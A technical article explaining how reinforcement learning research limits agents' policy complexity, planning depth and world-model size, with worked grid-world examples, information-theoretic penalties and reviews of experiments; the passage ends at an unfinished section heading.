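# Limiting planning depth and policy complexity in reinforcement learning agents

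## The parts of an agent and how each can be limited

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a number that measures how good the result was (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Atari games and control robots. Most research in the field tries to increase the reward an agent collects, but a smaller line of work deliberately limits how closely the agent's actions may depend on its situation, how many steps ahead it may look before acting, or how detailed a picture of its surroundings it may store. These limits apply to different parts of the agent, though papers tend to use the word "complexity" for all of them.

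### A task small enough to work by hand

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a textbook example, a grid four cells wide and three high with a wall in one cell and eleven open cells. The agent starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the wall or the edge leaves it where it was. Entering the top right cell gives a reward of 1, entering the cell just below it gives a reward of −1, and either one ends the episode. All other moves give no reward. The quickest safe route is up, up, right, right, right.

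Formally this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's aim is to maximise

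r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so a later reward counts for less. Abel sets γ to 0.99. The reward at the end of the five-move route then counts for 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. With γ at 0.5 it would count for 0.06. A rough guide to how far ahead rewards still matter is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps in the first case and 2 in the second.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function is the agent's estimate of the total future reward obtainable from a state, and the best achievable values satisfy an equation named after Richard Bellman:

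V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The transition function T and the reward function R belong to the environment. An agent that keeps its own version of them has a world model, and the part of the agent that uses this model to compare courses of action before acting is the planner. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with all values at zero and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. In the grid, the cell beside the goal reaches a value of 1 after one sweep through the states, and the starting cell reaches 0.96 after five.

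### Which agents have which parts

Not every agent has all of these. Q-learning, the classic model-free method, stores one number Q(s,a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the reward that follows from taking that action there. After each move it shifts the number a little, by a learning rate α, towards what just happened:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The agent looks up the current cell and usually takes the action with the highest number. It has a value function and a policy that follows from it, but no world model or planner. Abel compared this Q-learning agent on the grid with R-Max, an algorithm that builds a world model, assumes the maximum reward for anything it has not yet tried, and plans accordingly. R-Max found the best route within about ten episodes, and Q-learning took longer. A refined version of Q-learning, still without a world model, learned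 about as fast as R-Max, so the world model alone does not explain why R-Max was faster than basic Q-learning.

By contrast, a tree-search agent uses a world model to simulate sequences of actions from its current state, then picks the first move of the best sequence. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem of branching, in which each further step multiplies the number of plans to evaluate. With four actions, there are 256 sequences of four moves and 1,024 of five. In the grid, a search from the start must reach depth five to find a route to the reward. At depth four, it rates all four first moves equally. A depth of one is enough if the agent also has an accurate value function to evaluate the cells where its search stops.

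In a third arrangement, the agent uses a world model to train its policy but not to plan its actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and trained another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. Then they searched for a good policy entirely inside this learned simulation and moved the result to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average (750 counts as solving the task). The agent uses its world model mostly during training and simulates nothing when it acts.

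In this arrangement, the policy can exploit errors in the model. For example, some early policies moved in ways that made the simulated monsters stop firing. Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the simulation. At the lowest setting, the policy scored 2,086 in simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random. With more randomness, it scored 918 in simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

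### Measuring information

To limit how much a policy depends on the state, one has to measure the dependence, and the tools come from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For actions that occur with probabilities p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) On the best route through the grid the agent goes up in two cells and right in three, so the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97 bits.

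Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the state:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) describes the mutual information between state and action as how much the state reveals about which action the agent will select. On the best route, the cell determines the action, so H(A|S) is zero and the mutual information is the full 0.97 bits. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin in every cell to choose between up and right, the entropy of its actions rises to 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero because the cell reveals nothing about the action. Most of the literature calls this mutual information policy complexity, and by this measure a random policy is as simple as one that always goes up.

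The last tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

If q is the agent's average behaviour on the route, 0.4 up and 0.6 right, the divergence is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits, in a cell where the agent always goes up, and 0.74 bits in a cell where it always goes right. The average over the five cells is 0.97 bits, the same as the mutual information, because mutual information is the expected divergence of the policy in each state from the agent's average distribution over actions. Wu and Sims (2026) use this identity in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* to penalize an agent at each step. The average distribution is the reference policy here, the default from which departures are penalized. If the reference is instead an even spread over all four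 actions, the divergence is 2 bits in every cell on the route. The order of the two distributions also matters. The divergence of the average from a policy that always goes up is infinite, because the average includes moves to the right, which that policy never makes.

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, applies these measures to compression. The rate is the information that a compressed description keeps, and the distortion is the loss caused by what it drops. The theory is used to find the lowest rate that keeps the expected distortion below a given level. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, apply the theory to behaviour. They treat the policy as a communication channel with the state as its input and the action as its output, and they define distortion as lost reward.

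In the grid, the best route uses 0.97 bits per decision and has a value of 0.96. Choosing up or right with equal probability uses no information about the cell and has a value of only about 0.22, because it often leads to the penalty. Choosing up 85 percent of the time and right otherwise also uses zero bits, but has a value of about 0.75. The agent moves up the left side, where the walls keep it until it eventually drifts right to the goal. Ignoring the state therefore loses about 0.21 in this task, provided that the agent chooses its default probabilities well.

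### Hard limits and prices

There are two ways to write down a restriction. One sets a ceiling C:

maximise expected reward, subject to I(S;A) ≤ C

The other sets a price λ, the reward that the agent forfeits for each unit of information it uses:

maximise expected reward − λ I(S;A)

A penalty of λ per bit of policy complexity and a ceiling C on that complexity are closely related. The reward-complexity curve shows the highest reward achievable at each level of policy complexity. It typically rises steeply and then flattens, because the first bits are used where they raise reward most. With the penalty, an agent adds complexity until the next bit would raise reward by less than λ, so it stops where the slope of the curve equals λ. With a ceiling that binds, the agent stops at C, and the slope there equals the penalty that would have led to the same policy. This penalty is called a Lagrange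 multiplier. If the ceiling is higher than the task can use, the corresponding penalty is zero.

In the grid, the best route uses 0.97 more bits than the biased coin and earns about 0.21 more reward. Between these two policies, the agent should prefer the coin once the penalty exceeds roughly 0.22 per bit.

Lai and Gershman note that the problem can also be posed as minimising complexity for a fixed target reward. This leads to the same policy if the target is the highest reward achievable under the complexity ceiling. *Decision, Inference, and Information* also presents action selection this way, with a threshold on expected cost, and recovers the whole range of trade-offs by varying a single weight. The meaning of β differs between papers. Wu and Sims use it for λ itself, the weight on complexity. In Lai and Gershman's formulas, and in Liu and Gershman's *Action subsampling supports policy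 compression in large action spaces* (2025), β multiplies the reward, so it equals 1/λ and grows as the agent uses more information. In Abel's version of rate-distortion theory, β multiplies the distortion, and again λ = 1/β.

The choice between a ceiling on information and a penalty per bit still matters in practice. A ceiling in bits means the same thing in every task, but a penalty is in units of reward, so its effect depends on how much reward is at stake. Wu and Sims tried penalties from 0 to 5 in two tasks, one where the worst single outcome loses 10 units of reward and one where it loses 100, and a penalty of 5 restricts the agent much more in the first. A penalty also lets the agent use more information where it is worth more, while a ceiling holds even when slightly more information would greatly increase reward. The two methods are exactly equivalent only if the curve relating reward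 to information bends the same way throughout. If the curve has a dent, which can happen when a neural network can represent only some policies, a ceiling can reach the points inside the dent but no penalty can.

Both forms of limit also apply to quantities other than information. A designer can cap planning depth at five steps or penalize every simulated step. The world model can be limited in the same ways. For example, Abel considers an objective that adds the number of states the agent distinguishes to a weighted measure of the value it loses by merging states.

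### Four things called complexity

Policy complexity, as defined above, is the number of bits of state information per decision. Liu and Gershman point out that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so its maximum in the grid is 2 bits, regardless of the grid's size.

The length of the policy's description is a separate quantity, which *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines as the minimum number of bits needed to encode the policy within a chosen coding class. A plain table of the grid policy lists one of four actions for each of the nine cells in which the agent can act, which takes 18 bits. In general, such a table takes n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) derives the same expression for how much one learns about an environment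 from its optimal policy. A different code may take fewer bits, so the definition has to name the coding class.

Policy complexity, measured as the mutual information between states and actions, can be arbitrarily smaller or larger than the number of bits needed to write the policy down. In a maze with a million cells, where the right move is up or right with no pattern to it, policy complexity is at most 1 bit because there are only two actions, but a table of the moves needs a million bits. If a screen instead shows, at random, which of 1,024 buttons to press, the rule fits in a line, but each decision uses 10 bits of information about the state. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* describes mutual information as the average number of bits "necessary to encode a policy", a phrase that could be mistaken for the length of the written policy but refers to the rate at which state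 information passes through to actions.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with a simple default policy and a more capable policy that can override it. The objective is expected reward minus λ times the sum of the default policy's description length and the overriding policy's divergence from the default. The researchers approximate the description length by adding noise to the default network's weights and rewarding high noise, since a noisy weight can carry little information.

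Planning depth, the number of steps that the planner simulates explicitly, is separate from policy complexity. A tree search of depth five and a finished Q-learning table send the agent along the same route, with the same 0.97 bits of policy complexity, although the table involves no lookahead. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) makes a similar point about policy descriptions, which can differ greatly in complexity even when two agents perform the same actions.

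The size of the world model completes the list, and here the clearest case is the other agent in *World Models*, which drives a car around a track. Its vision network has 4,348,547 parameters, its memory network, which predicts what comes next, has 422,368, and the controller that picks the actions has 867. So the world model is about 5,500 times the size of the controller. The controller is a single linear formula. It reads the compressed image and the internal state of the memory network and simulates no futures. (A trained network may still compare futures somewhere inside its own calculations, which researchers call implicit planning, but there is no planner in the design.)

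| Quantity | Lookup-table agent, grid | Tree-search agent, grid | Car-racing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy complexity | 0.97 bits per decision | 0.97 bits per decision | not measured |
| Description of the policy | 18 bits as a plain table | search program, no stored policy | 867 parameters |
| Planning depth | 0 steps | 5 steps | 0 steps |
| World model | none | 36 entries | about 4.77 million parameters |

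The car racer averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task. The average fell to 632 when the controller could read only the vision network. Adding a hidden layer to that controller, which made the policy more complex, raised the average to 788. These results suggest that much of the racer's skill came from the memory network's predictions, although the controller that reads both networks also has more inputs, and hence more parameters, than the simple vision-only controller. Keeping the controller to 867 parameters limits the length of its description, but not necessarily how many bits of state information its steering uses, since a short formula applied to a rich input can respond to every bend in the track.

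### Why anyone would want a weaker agent

The oldest reason for limiting an agent is to save computation. Ho and colleagues observe that the computation needed for learning and planning grows exponentially with the size of a problem, and that agents can reduce it by ignoring detail. Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect what it should do, so a state abstraction, a mapping that treats several states as one, can merge each row of cells into a single state. When Abel timed value iteration with and without such abstractions, they saved a lot of time in two kinds of problem with a lot of irrelevant detail and a modest amount in two with less. The resulting policies were equally good in all four.

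Limiting complexity may also help an agent generalise, though the evidence for this is more mixed. Moskovitz and colleagues trained an agent with complexity penalties on some goals in a grid, and it found the shortest path to new goals after fewer attempts than an agent without the penalties. Wu and Sims moved their agents through a sequence of 20 related layouts. A higher penalty on information reduced the drop in reward at each change of layout, but also lowered the reward once the agent had adapted. Whether the higher penalty helps overall depends on how often the environment changes.

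Psychologists use limited agents to model people's own limits. Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of several images. The participants favoured keys that were useful across many images, and did so more strongly under time pressure, as a model with a ceiling on policy complexity predicts. Models without that ceiling fitted worse. Wu and Sims's model predicts that reaction times grow with the policy's divergence from the default in each state, but they have shown this only in simulation, with arbitrarily chosen constants.

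Another reason to limit agents is the hope that people will be able to anticipate their behaviour. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) presents a method for training agents to earn reward while keeping the description of their action sequences short. The choice of complexity measure matters here, because the coin-tossing agent in the grid has a policy complexity of zero even though nobody can predict its next move.

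Limiting one part of an agent may make it rely more on another, as the car racer did when its controller gained a hidden layer in place of the memory network. Whether a limit on one part makes the whole agent simpler depends on how often this compensation happens and how much of the lost reward it recovers.

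## Charging the policy for information about the state

The most direct way to make an agent's actions depend less on the state is to penalize policy complexity. The resulting problem has an exact solution for a single decision, and the algorithms for longer tasks build on that solution.

### A single decision

Suppose the agent meets state s with probability p(s), takes one action a and receives a reward r(s,a). Its policy π(a|s) should maximise

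Σ p(s) π(a|s) r(s,a) − λ I(S;A)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The awkward part is the mutual information, because it compares the policy in each state with the agent's average distribution over actions. That average shifts whenever the policy changes in any state, so one cannot solve the problem one state at a time.

To get round this, one can charge the agent for its divergence from some reference policy q, and then choose q as well. For any q,

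Σ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(p̄‖q)

where p̄ is the agent's actual average distribution over actions. The last term is never negative, and it is zero when q equals p̄. So the mutual information is the smallest charge that any reference policy can produce, and it makes no difference whether the agent pays for mutual information or pays for divergence from a q that it may choose freely. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, arrive at their penalty in this way, starting from an ordinary penalty with a fixed q.

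For a fixed q, each state is a separate problem:

maximise Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − λ ln(π(a|s)/q(a))]

with the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

r(s,a) − λ ln(π(a|s)/q(a)) − λ − μ = 0

where μ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Since λ and μ are the same for every action, they only affect the normalisation, and the solution is

π(a|s) = q(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ q(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

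At the optimum q is the agent's own average, so the agent weights each action by how often it takes that action overall, times exp(reward/λ). An action that pays λ more than another gains a factor of e, about 2.72, in its odds. When information is cheap, the exponential dominates and the agent picks the best action in each state. When information is expensive, the average frequencies dominate and the agent does much the same thing everywhere. (The natural logarithm makes λ a price per nat here. Multiplying it by 0.69 gives the price per bit.)

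### Two states, two actions

Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. By symmetry, the agent presses each button half the time overall, so the average frequencies cancel and the probability of pressing the correct button is e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1). Substituting the solution into the objective shows that the reward left after the charge is λ ln Z(s).

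| Price per nat | Probability of the correct action (also the expected reward) | Information used | Reward after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.16 bits | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.47 bits | 0.717 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.87 bits | 0.831 |

Always pressing the correct button would take a full bit and earn a reward of 1. When the price falls from 1 to 0.5, the agent uses another 0.31 bits and earns another 0.15. When it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent uses another 0.40 bits but earns only 0.10 more, because the last errors take the most information to remove. Improving from chance, 50 percent correct, to 55 percent takes only 0.007 bits, so the agent in this task never ignores the state completely, however high the price.

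### Computing the policy when the actions are not symmetric

Without the symmetry, the policy and the average action frequencies depend on each other. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, from information theory, solves for both by alternating between them. It starts from any policy that gives every action some probability, computes that policy's average action frequencies, uses the formula above to compute the best policy for those frequencies, and repeats.

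In the two-button task with λ at 0.5, suppose the starting policy presses the left button 90 percent of the time in both states. The first update raises the probability of pressing left to 0.985 in the state where left is rewarded and lowers it to 0.549 in the other, for an average of 0.77. Further updates bring the average to 0.63, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.51, and it converges to one half. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) prove in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that if the first policy is uniform, the shortfall from the best achievable objective, averaged over M rounds, is at most λ ln(m)/M for m actions. With two actions and λ at 0.5, this bound is 0.035 after ten rounds. The starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability because each update multiplies by the action's average frequency, so an action with frequency zero stays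 at zero.

An example from Lai and Gershman, with three states and three actions, shows the effect of the averages. Action 1 is rewarded in two of the states, action 2 is rewarded in the third, and action 3 is never rewarded. If the states are equally likely and the penalty is 1 per nat of information about the state, the algorithm converges to a policy that never takes action 3 and takes action 1 in 86 percent of decisions. The policy takes action 1 94 percent of the time in the states where it is rewarded, and still takes it 69 percent of the time in the third state, where it is not. The average reward is 0.731, and the policy uses only 0.08 bits per decision.

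Once the penalty reaches 1 per bit (1.44 per nat), this agent ignores the state and always takes action 1, for an average reward of two thirds. A high enough penalty can therefore make the agent ignore the state entirely when one action is good in most states, but not when different actions are best equally often.

### Why an entropy bonus is a different charge

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already reward an agent for acting unpredictably. They add λ times the entropy of the policy in the current state to the reward, mainly so that the agent keeps exploring. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular training algorithm, often includes such a bonus. At first sight this looks like a charge on information, since a policy with high entropy in every state cannot depend much on the state. But for m actions,

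H(π(·|s)) = ln m − D(π(·|s)‖uniform)

so the bonus is, apart from a constant, a charge for departing from an even spread over the actions. It fixes q instead of letting it adapt. From the identity for an arbitrary q, the average charge comes to

I(S;A) + ln m − H(A)

and the agent therefore pays for having favourite actions as well as for using the state. An agent that always goes up has a policy complexity of zero, but an entropy bonus treats it as being as far from the default as a policy can be.

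In the three-state task, an agent with an entropy bonus does worse than one with the adaptive default. At the same λ of 1, the average frequencies drop out of the formula, which becomes the ordinary softmax rule, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(reward/λ). The agent takes the correct action 58 percent of the time and each of the wrong ones 21 percent, including action 3, which is never useful. It earns 0.576 and uses 0.11 bits, which is less reward and more information than with the adaptive default. At very high values of λ, the agent with the bonus acts at random and earns one third, half of what the other agent gets by always taking action 1. Leibfried and Grau-Moya found the same pattern in a 16 by 16 grid. When information was penalized most heavily, the values with a uniform default matched those of random movement, while the values with an adaptive default matched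 those of the best policy that ignores the state. Liu and Gershman note that the two rules coincide when the best average action frequencies are uniform, as in the two-button task.

Another, smaller difference comes from the constant ln m, which does not matter in a task of fixed length. When the agent can end the episode, however, an entropy bonus rewards it for every additional step, while a divergence penalty encourages it to finish early.

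*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces PPO's entropy bonus with a "complexity bonus" based on a measure from physics, which combines the entropy of the action distribution with its distance from the uniform distribution. The measure is zero for both a deterministic choice and a completely random one. The bonus rewards the agent for this kind of complexity, regardless of whether its actions depend on the state.

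### From one decision to a sequence

In a longer task the agent pays at every step, and the objective becomes

E Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) − λ ln(π(aₜ|sₜ)/q(aₜ))]

which the agent maximises over both π and q. (How charges behave when they accumulate over a whole course of action is the subject of the next section.) The solution has the same form as before, with the action value Q(s,a) in place of the immediate reward:

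π(a|s) ∝ q(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Here Q includes the agent's expected future charges. The best q for a given policy is again the agent's average distribution over actions, now taken over the states the policy visits.

Grau-Moya and colleagues learn this average during training. After each step, they move q a little towards the policy in the current state, while a variant of Q-learning updates the action values. When the agent explores, it draws actions from q instead of choosing evenly among them, so it tries generally useful actions more often. In a corridor of 3 by 20 cells with the goal at the right-hand end, this agent learned faster than plain Q-learning and soft Q-learning, which uses an entropy bonus. In an 8 by 8 grid where the agent has to go left exactly once, it did about as well as the others. Both results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

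They then compared three agents on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, a deep Q-network without any such term averaged 356, soft Q-learning averaged 389, and the agent with the learned default averaged 413 and was best in 11 of the games. These figures use each agent's best snapshot from training, a measure the researchers consider not very robust. The gap was wider in median scores at the end of training, when the agent with the learned default scored about 30 percent higher than soft Q-learning and 50 percent higher than the deep Q-network. Part of the gain could have come from its better exploration, so they gave soft Q-learning the same way of exploring in eight of the games. Soft Q-learning improved slightly but did not catch up, so the change in the learned values mattered too.

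This is evidence that charging for information can help an agent learn, but it is weaker evidence about limited agents, because Grau-Moya and colleagues relaxed the charge during training. In the grids, the weight on the charge fell towards zero, and the finished agent was close to an ordinary Q-learning agent. In the Atari games, they tied the weight to the current error in the value estimates. The ratio of the highest estimated value to the weight rose or was already high in most games, so the charge had limited influence on the final policy.

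### Two actor-critic algorithms

For robot control, where actions are continuous quantities such as motor forces, most researchers use actor-critic methods. These train one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate their value (the critic).

Leibfried and Grau-Moya added a penalty for using information about the state to an actor-critic method. The penalty depends on the average distribution over actions, which depends on the policy in all states at once, so the usual proofs that value iteration converges do not apply. They avoid part of the problem by assuming a fixed distribution over states when they compute the average. With that assumption, the Blahut-Arimoto rounds provably find the best policy for any given set of values. They observed in grid worlds that the values also converge, but did not prove it. A fixed distribution over states makes little sense for robots,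 since many combinations of joint angles and speeds can never occur. Their algorithm therefore trains a third network on stored recent experience to reproduce the agent's average actions, and penalizes the actor for departing from that network's output.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya tested their algorithm on eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, from balancing a pendulum to making a humanoid walk, with ten seeds each. They mainly compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, in a version that differed only in having a uniform default. They also used two other standard algorithms, DDPG and PPO, as baselines. They published learning curves rather than final scores. Their algorithm consistently beat SAC on the simpler tasks. On the harder ones it beat DDPG and PPO but only sometimes SAC, with the clearest gain on a four-legged robot called Ant. Its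 best reward during training was clearly higher than SAC's in five of the eight tasks. One of the ten Ant runs deteriorated late in training. They also caution that the method favours actions close to past ones, which may not be the best actions. The weight on the information penalty stayed constant here, so these agents, unlike the Atari agents, were still penalised for using information at the end of training.

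In *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) focused more on whether such agents cope with change. Their capacity-limited actor-critic modifies SAC similarly, but instead of training another network, it approximates the agent's average action distribution as a normal distribution, using a running mean and variance of its actions. They compared it with SAC and with their own imitation of Grau-Moya and colleagues' method, which uses the same code but lowers the weight on the information penalty during training and adds random exploration. They also derived a version with an information limit in bits, which adjusts the penalty weight during training until the policy meets the limit. This would remove the need to choose a new weight when the reward scale changes.

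In their first task, the agent moves along a chain of five states by choosing a number between 0 and 1. Its chance of advancing depends on how close that number is to the state's hidden value. The hidden values change every 50,000 steps but always come from the same distribution, with a mean of about 0.29, so an agent can learn a default that is roughly right in every version. Over 48 runs of each agent, the capacity-limited agent did worse than the others immediately after a change but soon overtook them. Malloy and colleagues say they designed the task to bring out this difference.

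The other tasks were the Ant, with 8 agents, and a double pendulum, with 20, both in another physics simulator, PyBullet. After training, the researchers changed the physics. For the Ant, they varied the friction, body mass and gravity by up to 5 percent in one test and by 5 to 10 percent in another, and the motor force by more. They had chosen the weight on information or entropy based on performance under normal physics, and it was the same for the capacity-limited agent and SAC (0.2 for the Ant and 2.0 for the pendulum). The capacity-limited agent kept most of its reward under the altered physics, while the others lost much more, especially on the Ant. Malloy and colleagues report these rewards as bar charts but do not report how many bits the trained policies used, so it is unclear how much simpler the more robust policies were.

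### MI-SARSA step by step

Wu and Sims add the same information penalty to SARSA, one of the oldest learning rules, and their version is simple enough to follow by hand. SARSA resembles Q-learning, except that it updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next rather than that of the best action. Their version, called MI-SARSA, works as follows.

1. It sets all action values Q(s,a) to zero and starts with a default q that is uniform over the actions.
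2. In each state, the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is.
3. After the action, the default moves a little towards it: every q(a) shrinks by a small fraction η, and the action just taken gains η.
4. The agent subtracts the charge from the reward it has received: r̂ = r − λ ln(π(a|s)/q(a)).
5. It chooses its next action a′ in the new state s′ and updates the value of the last one: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r̂ + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

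If the agent goes up with probability 0.8 in some cell and 0.4 of its recent moves were up, the penalty for going up there is λ ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69λ. If it takes an action that is less likely in this cell than in its recent moves overall, the logarithm is negative and the agent receives a bonus. On average over the agent's actions in a cell, the penalty is positive or zero.

MI-SARSA does not quite solve the original problem, because the rule in step 2 does not multiply by the average frequencies. The default reaches the policy only through the learned values. In a one-step task, Q(s,a) settles at r(s,a) − λ ln(π(a|s)/q(a)), and inserting this into the rule gives

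π(a|s) ∝ q(a)^(λ/(λ+τ)) exp(r(s,a)/(λ+τ))

This is the solution for an agent whose objective includes a penalty of λ per nat of information and an entropy bonus with weight τ. It is close to the original solution only when λ is much larger than τ. Even when λ is zero, the agent chooses with some randomness.

Wu and Sims tested it on two small grids with four moves. In Frozen Lake, an 8 by 8 grid with holes, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling into a hole. In Cliff Walking, a 4 by 12 grid, it gets −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff. For complexity penalty weights between 0 and 5, with 50 seeds per weight, they trained the agent for 1,000 episodes and then measured its return and policy complexity over another 100. (They estimated complexity as the average of ln(π(a|s)/q(a)) over the agent's moves.) In both grids, more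 complex policies got higher returns, which gives the expected reward-complexity curve. It is less clear which end of the curve is more reliable, because Wu and Sims write that simple policies varied more between seeds, but in their caption to the Cliff Walking plot they write that the variance was larger at the complex end.

### Does the charge make an agent more robust?

In their test with 20 successive layouts, Wu and Sims gave each agent 100 episodes per layout. The Frozen Lake layouts differed in where the holes were, and the Cliff Walking layouts after the original had three randomly placed monsters that ended the episode. They measured the effect of each layout change as the average return over the first 20 episodes in the new layout minus the average over the last 20 in the old one. They ran the test with 50 seeds at each of 51 settings of the information penalty.

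As the information penalty rose, the drop shrank and became an increase at the highest penalties, but the return at the end of each layout fell steadily in both grids.

However, a smaller drop may mean only that the agent's return was already low before the change. Suppose an agent without a charge averages −5 before a change and −20 just after it, while a heavily charged agent averages −25 both times. The first agent's return drops by 15 and the second's doesn't drop, yet the first still has the higher return in the new layout. An agent that moved at random throughout would show almost no drop. Robustness depends on the return just after the change, but Wu and Sims plot only the drop and the return at the end of each layout. One therefore cannot tell whether the charged agents were ever better off, even when the layout changed often.

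Slow learning also makes the measure harder to interpret. Wu and Sims point out that a heavily charged agent may still be improving after 100 episodes, so its early results in a new layout can beat its late results in the old one. They raise this to explain the positive values, but the same effect would also bring the negative values closer to zero. A fairer test would compare charged agents with uncharged ones that earn the same return before the change, for instance because they stopped training earlier or chose actions more randomly.

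The robot experiments of Malloy and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because they directly compare rewards under altered physics and the capacity-limited agent did not start from a low score. But their chain task shows the opposite pattern to the grids, since the limited agent did worse just after each change and recovered faster. Together, the experiments suggest that penalizing the use of information helps when the default is useful in the new environment, as it was by design in the chain. They do not show that the penalty generally makes an agent better prepared for change.

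Wu and Sims also report faster reaction times as a result, but they calculate these from the policy's divergence from its default rather than measure them, so a higher penalty on information shortens them more or less by definition. The pattern across the grid is more informative. Even under a high penalty, the agent departs from its default near the holes and along the cliff edge, where a mistake loses a lot of reward, so the model predicts that a person would hesitate there.

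The divergence seems to explain only part of how long people take to respond. Lai and Gershman measured response times and modelled them with two terms, the divergence of the chosen action from its average frequency and the entropy of the policy in that state. They needed the entropy term because in some conditions people's policies became more complex with practice while their responses kept getting faster. A formula with only the divergence, like Wu and Sims's, predicts slower responses in those conditions.

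### An agent can save information by going elsewhere

Mutual information depends on how often each state occurs as well as on the policy. These frequencies are fixed in the two-button task, but in most tasks they depend on the agent's own actions. If one of the two states occurred 90 percent of the time, an agent that always pressed the correct button would use 0.47 bits per decision instead of 1, even though its rule would be the same.

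A charged agent can exploit this. Suppose a grid has two exits with equal rewards, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Reaching the nearer exit takes ten moves, five up and five to the right, which comes to 1 bit per move or 10 bits in total. Reaching the other takes twelve moves, eleven to the right and one up, which comes to 0.41 bits per move or about 5 bits in total. Once the charge exceeds about 0.40 per bit, the agent does better by walking the two extra steps. The charge then changes where the agent goes without reducing its ability to respond to its surroundings.

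Leibfried and Grau-Moya fix the distribution over states in their proofs, which stops the agent from changing its default by visiting different states. The agent can still reduce its penalty by avoiding states that call for unusual actions, because it is penalized at each step. Both effects are possible in their robot algorithm and in those of Malloy and colleagues and of Wu and Sims, which all compute the default from the agent's own recent experience. When two agents differ in measured policy complexity, part of the difference may come from the states they visited.

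Policy complexity is averaged over the states the agent visits, so rare exceptions also add little to it. If an agent takes one action in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and a different action in the remaining one, and the state determines which, its policy complexity is only 0.011 bits per decision. The exception itself, though, is penalized for almost 10 bits, so the agent will make it if it gains roughly ten times the penalty per bit. During training, the same penalty can prevent the agent from finding a useful exception. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that if an action is useful once but usually brings negative reward, their method may give it such a low probability that the agent never tries it where it would help. They suggest adding some uniform exploration.

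## Charging for information over a whole course of action

The penalties in the previous section compare each action with how often the agent takes that action overall. They add up over an episode but don't depend on the order of the actions. Suppose an agent climbs a staircase-shaped path by alternating up and right for ten moves. It goes up half the time, so each move uses 1 bit and the path uses 10. An agent that makes five moves up and five to the right in no particular order also uses 10 bits. But an observer can predict the rest of the first agent's path after a few moves, while the second agent's moves could come in 252 different orders, and specifying which one takes about 8 bits.

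*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, by Tankred Saanum and four colleagues, includes a small navigation task in which the shortest path repeats up and right in this way. After training, soft actor-critic (SAC) chose at random among several paths. MIRACLE, Leibfried and Grau-Moya's actor-critic algorithm, tended to go up first and then right. The agents that were penalized for irregular sequences tended to take the repeating path.

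An agent can only plan around its information penalties if it knows what a choice will commit it to later. The oldest method in this section solves this problem. The more recent methods mostly work on making the default take past behaviour into account, because an agent can't benefit from a regular pattern otherwise.

### Information-to-go

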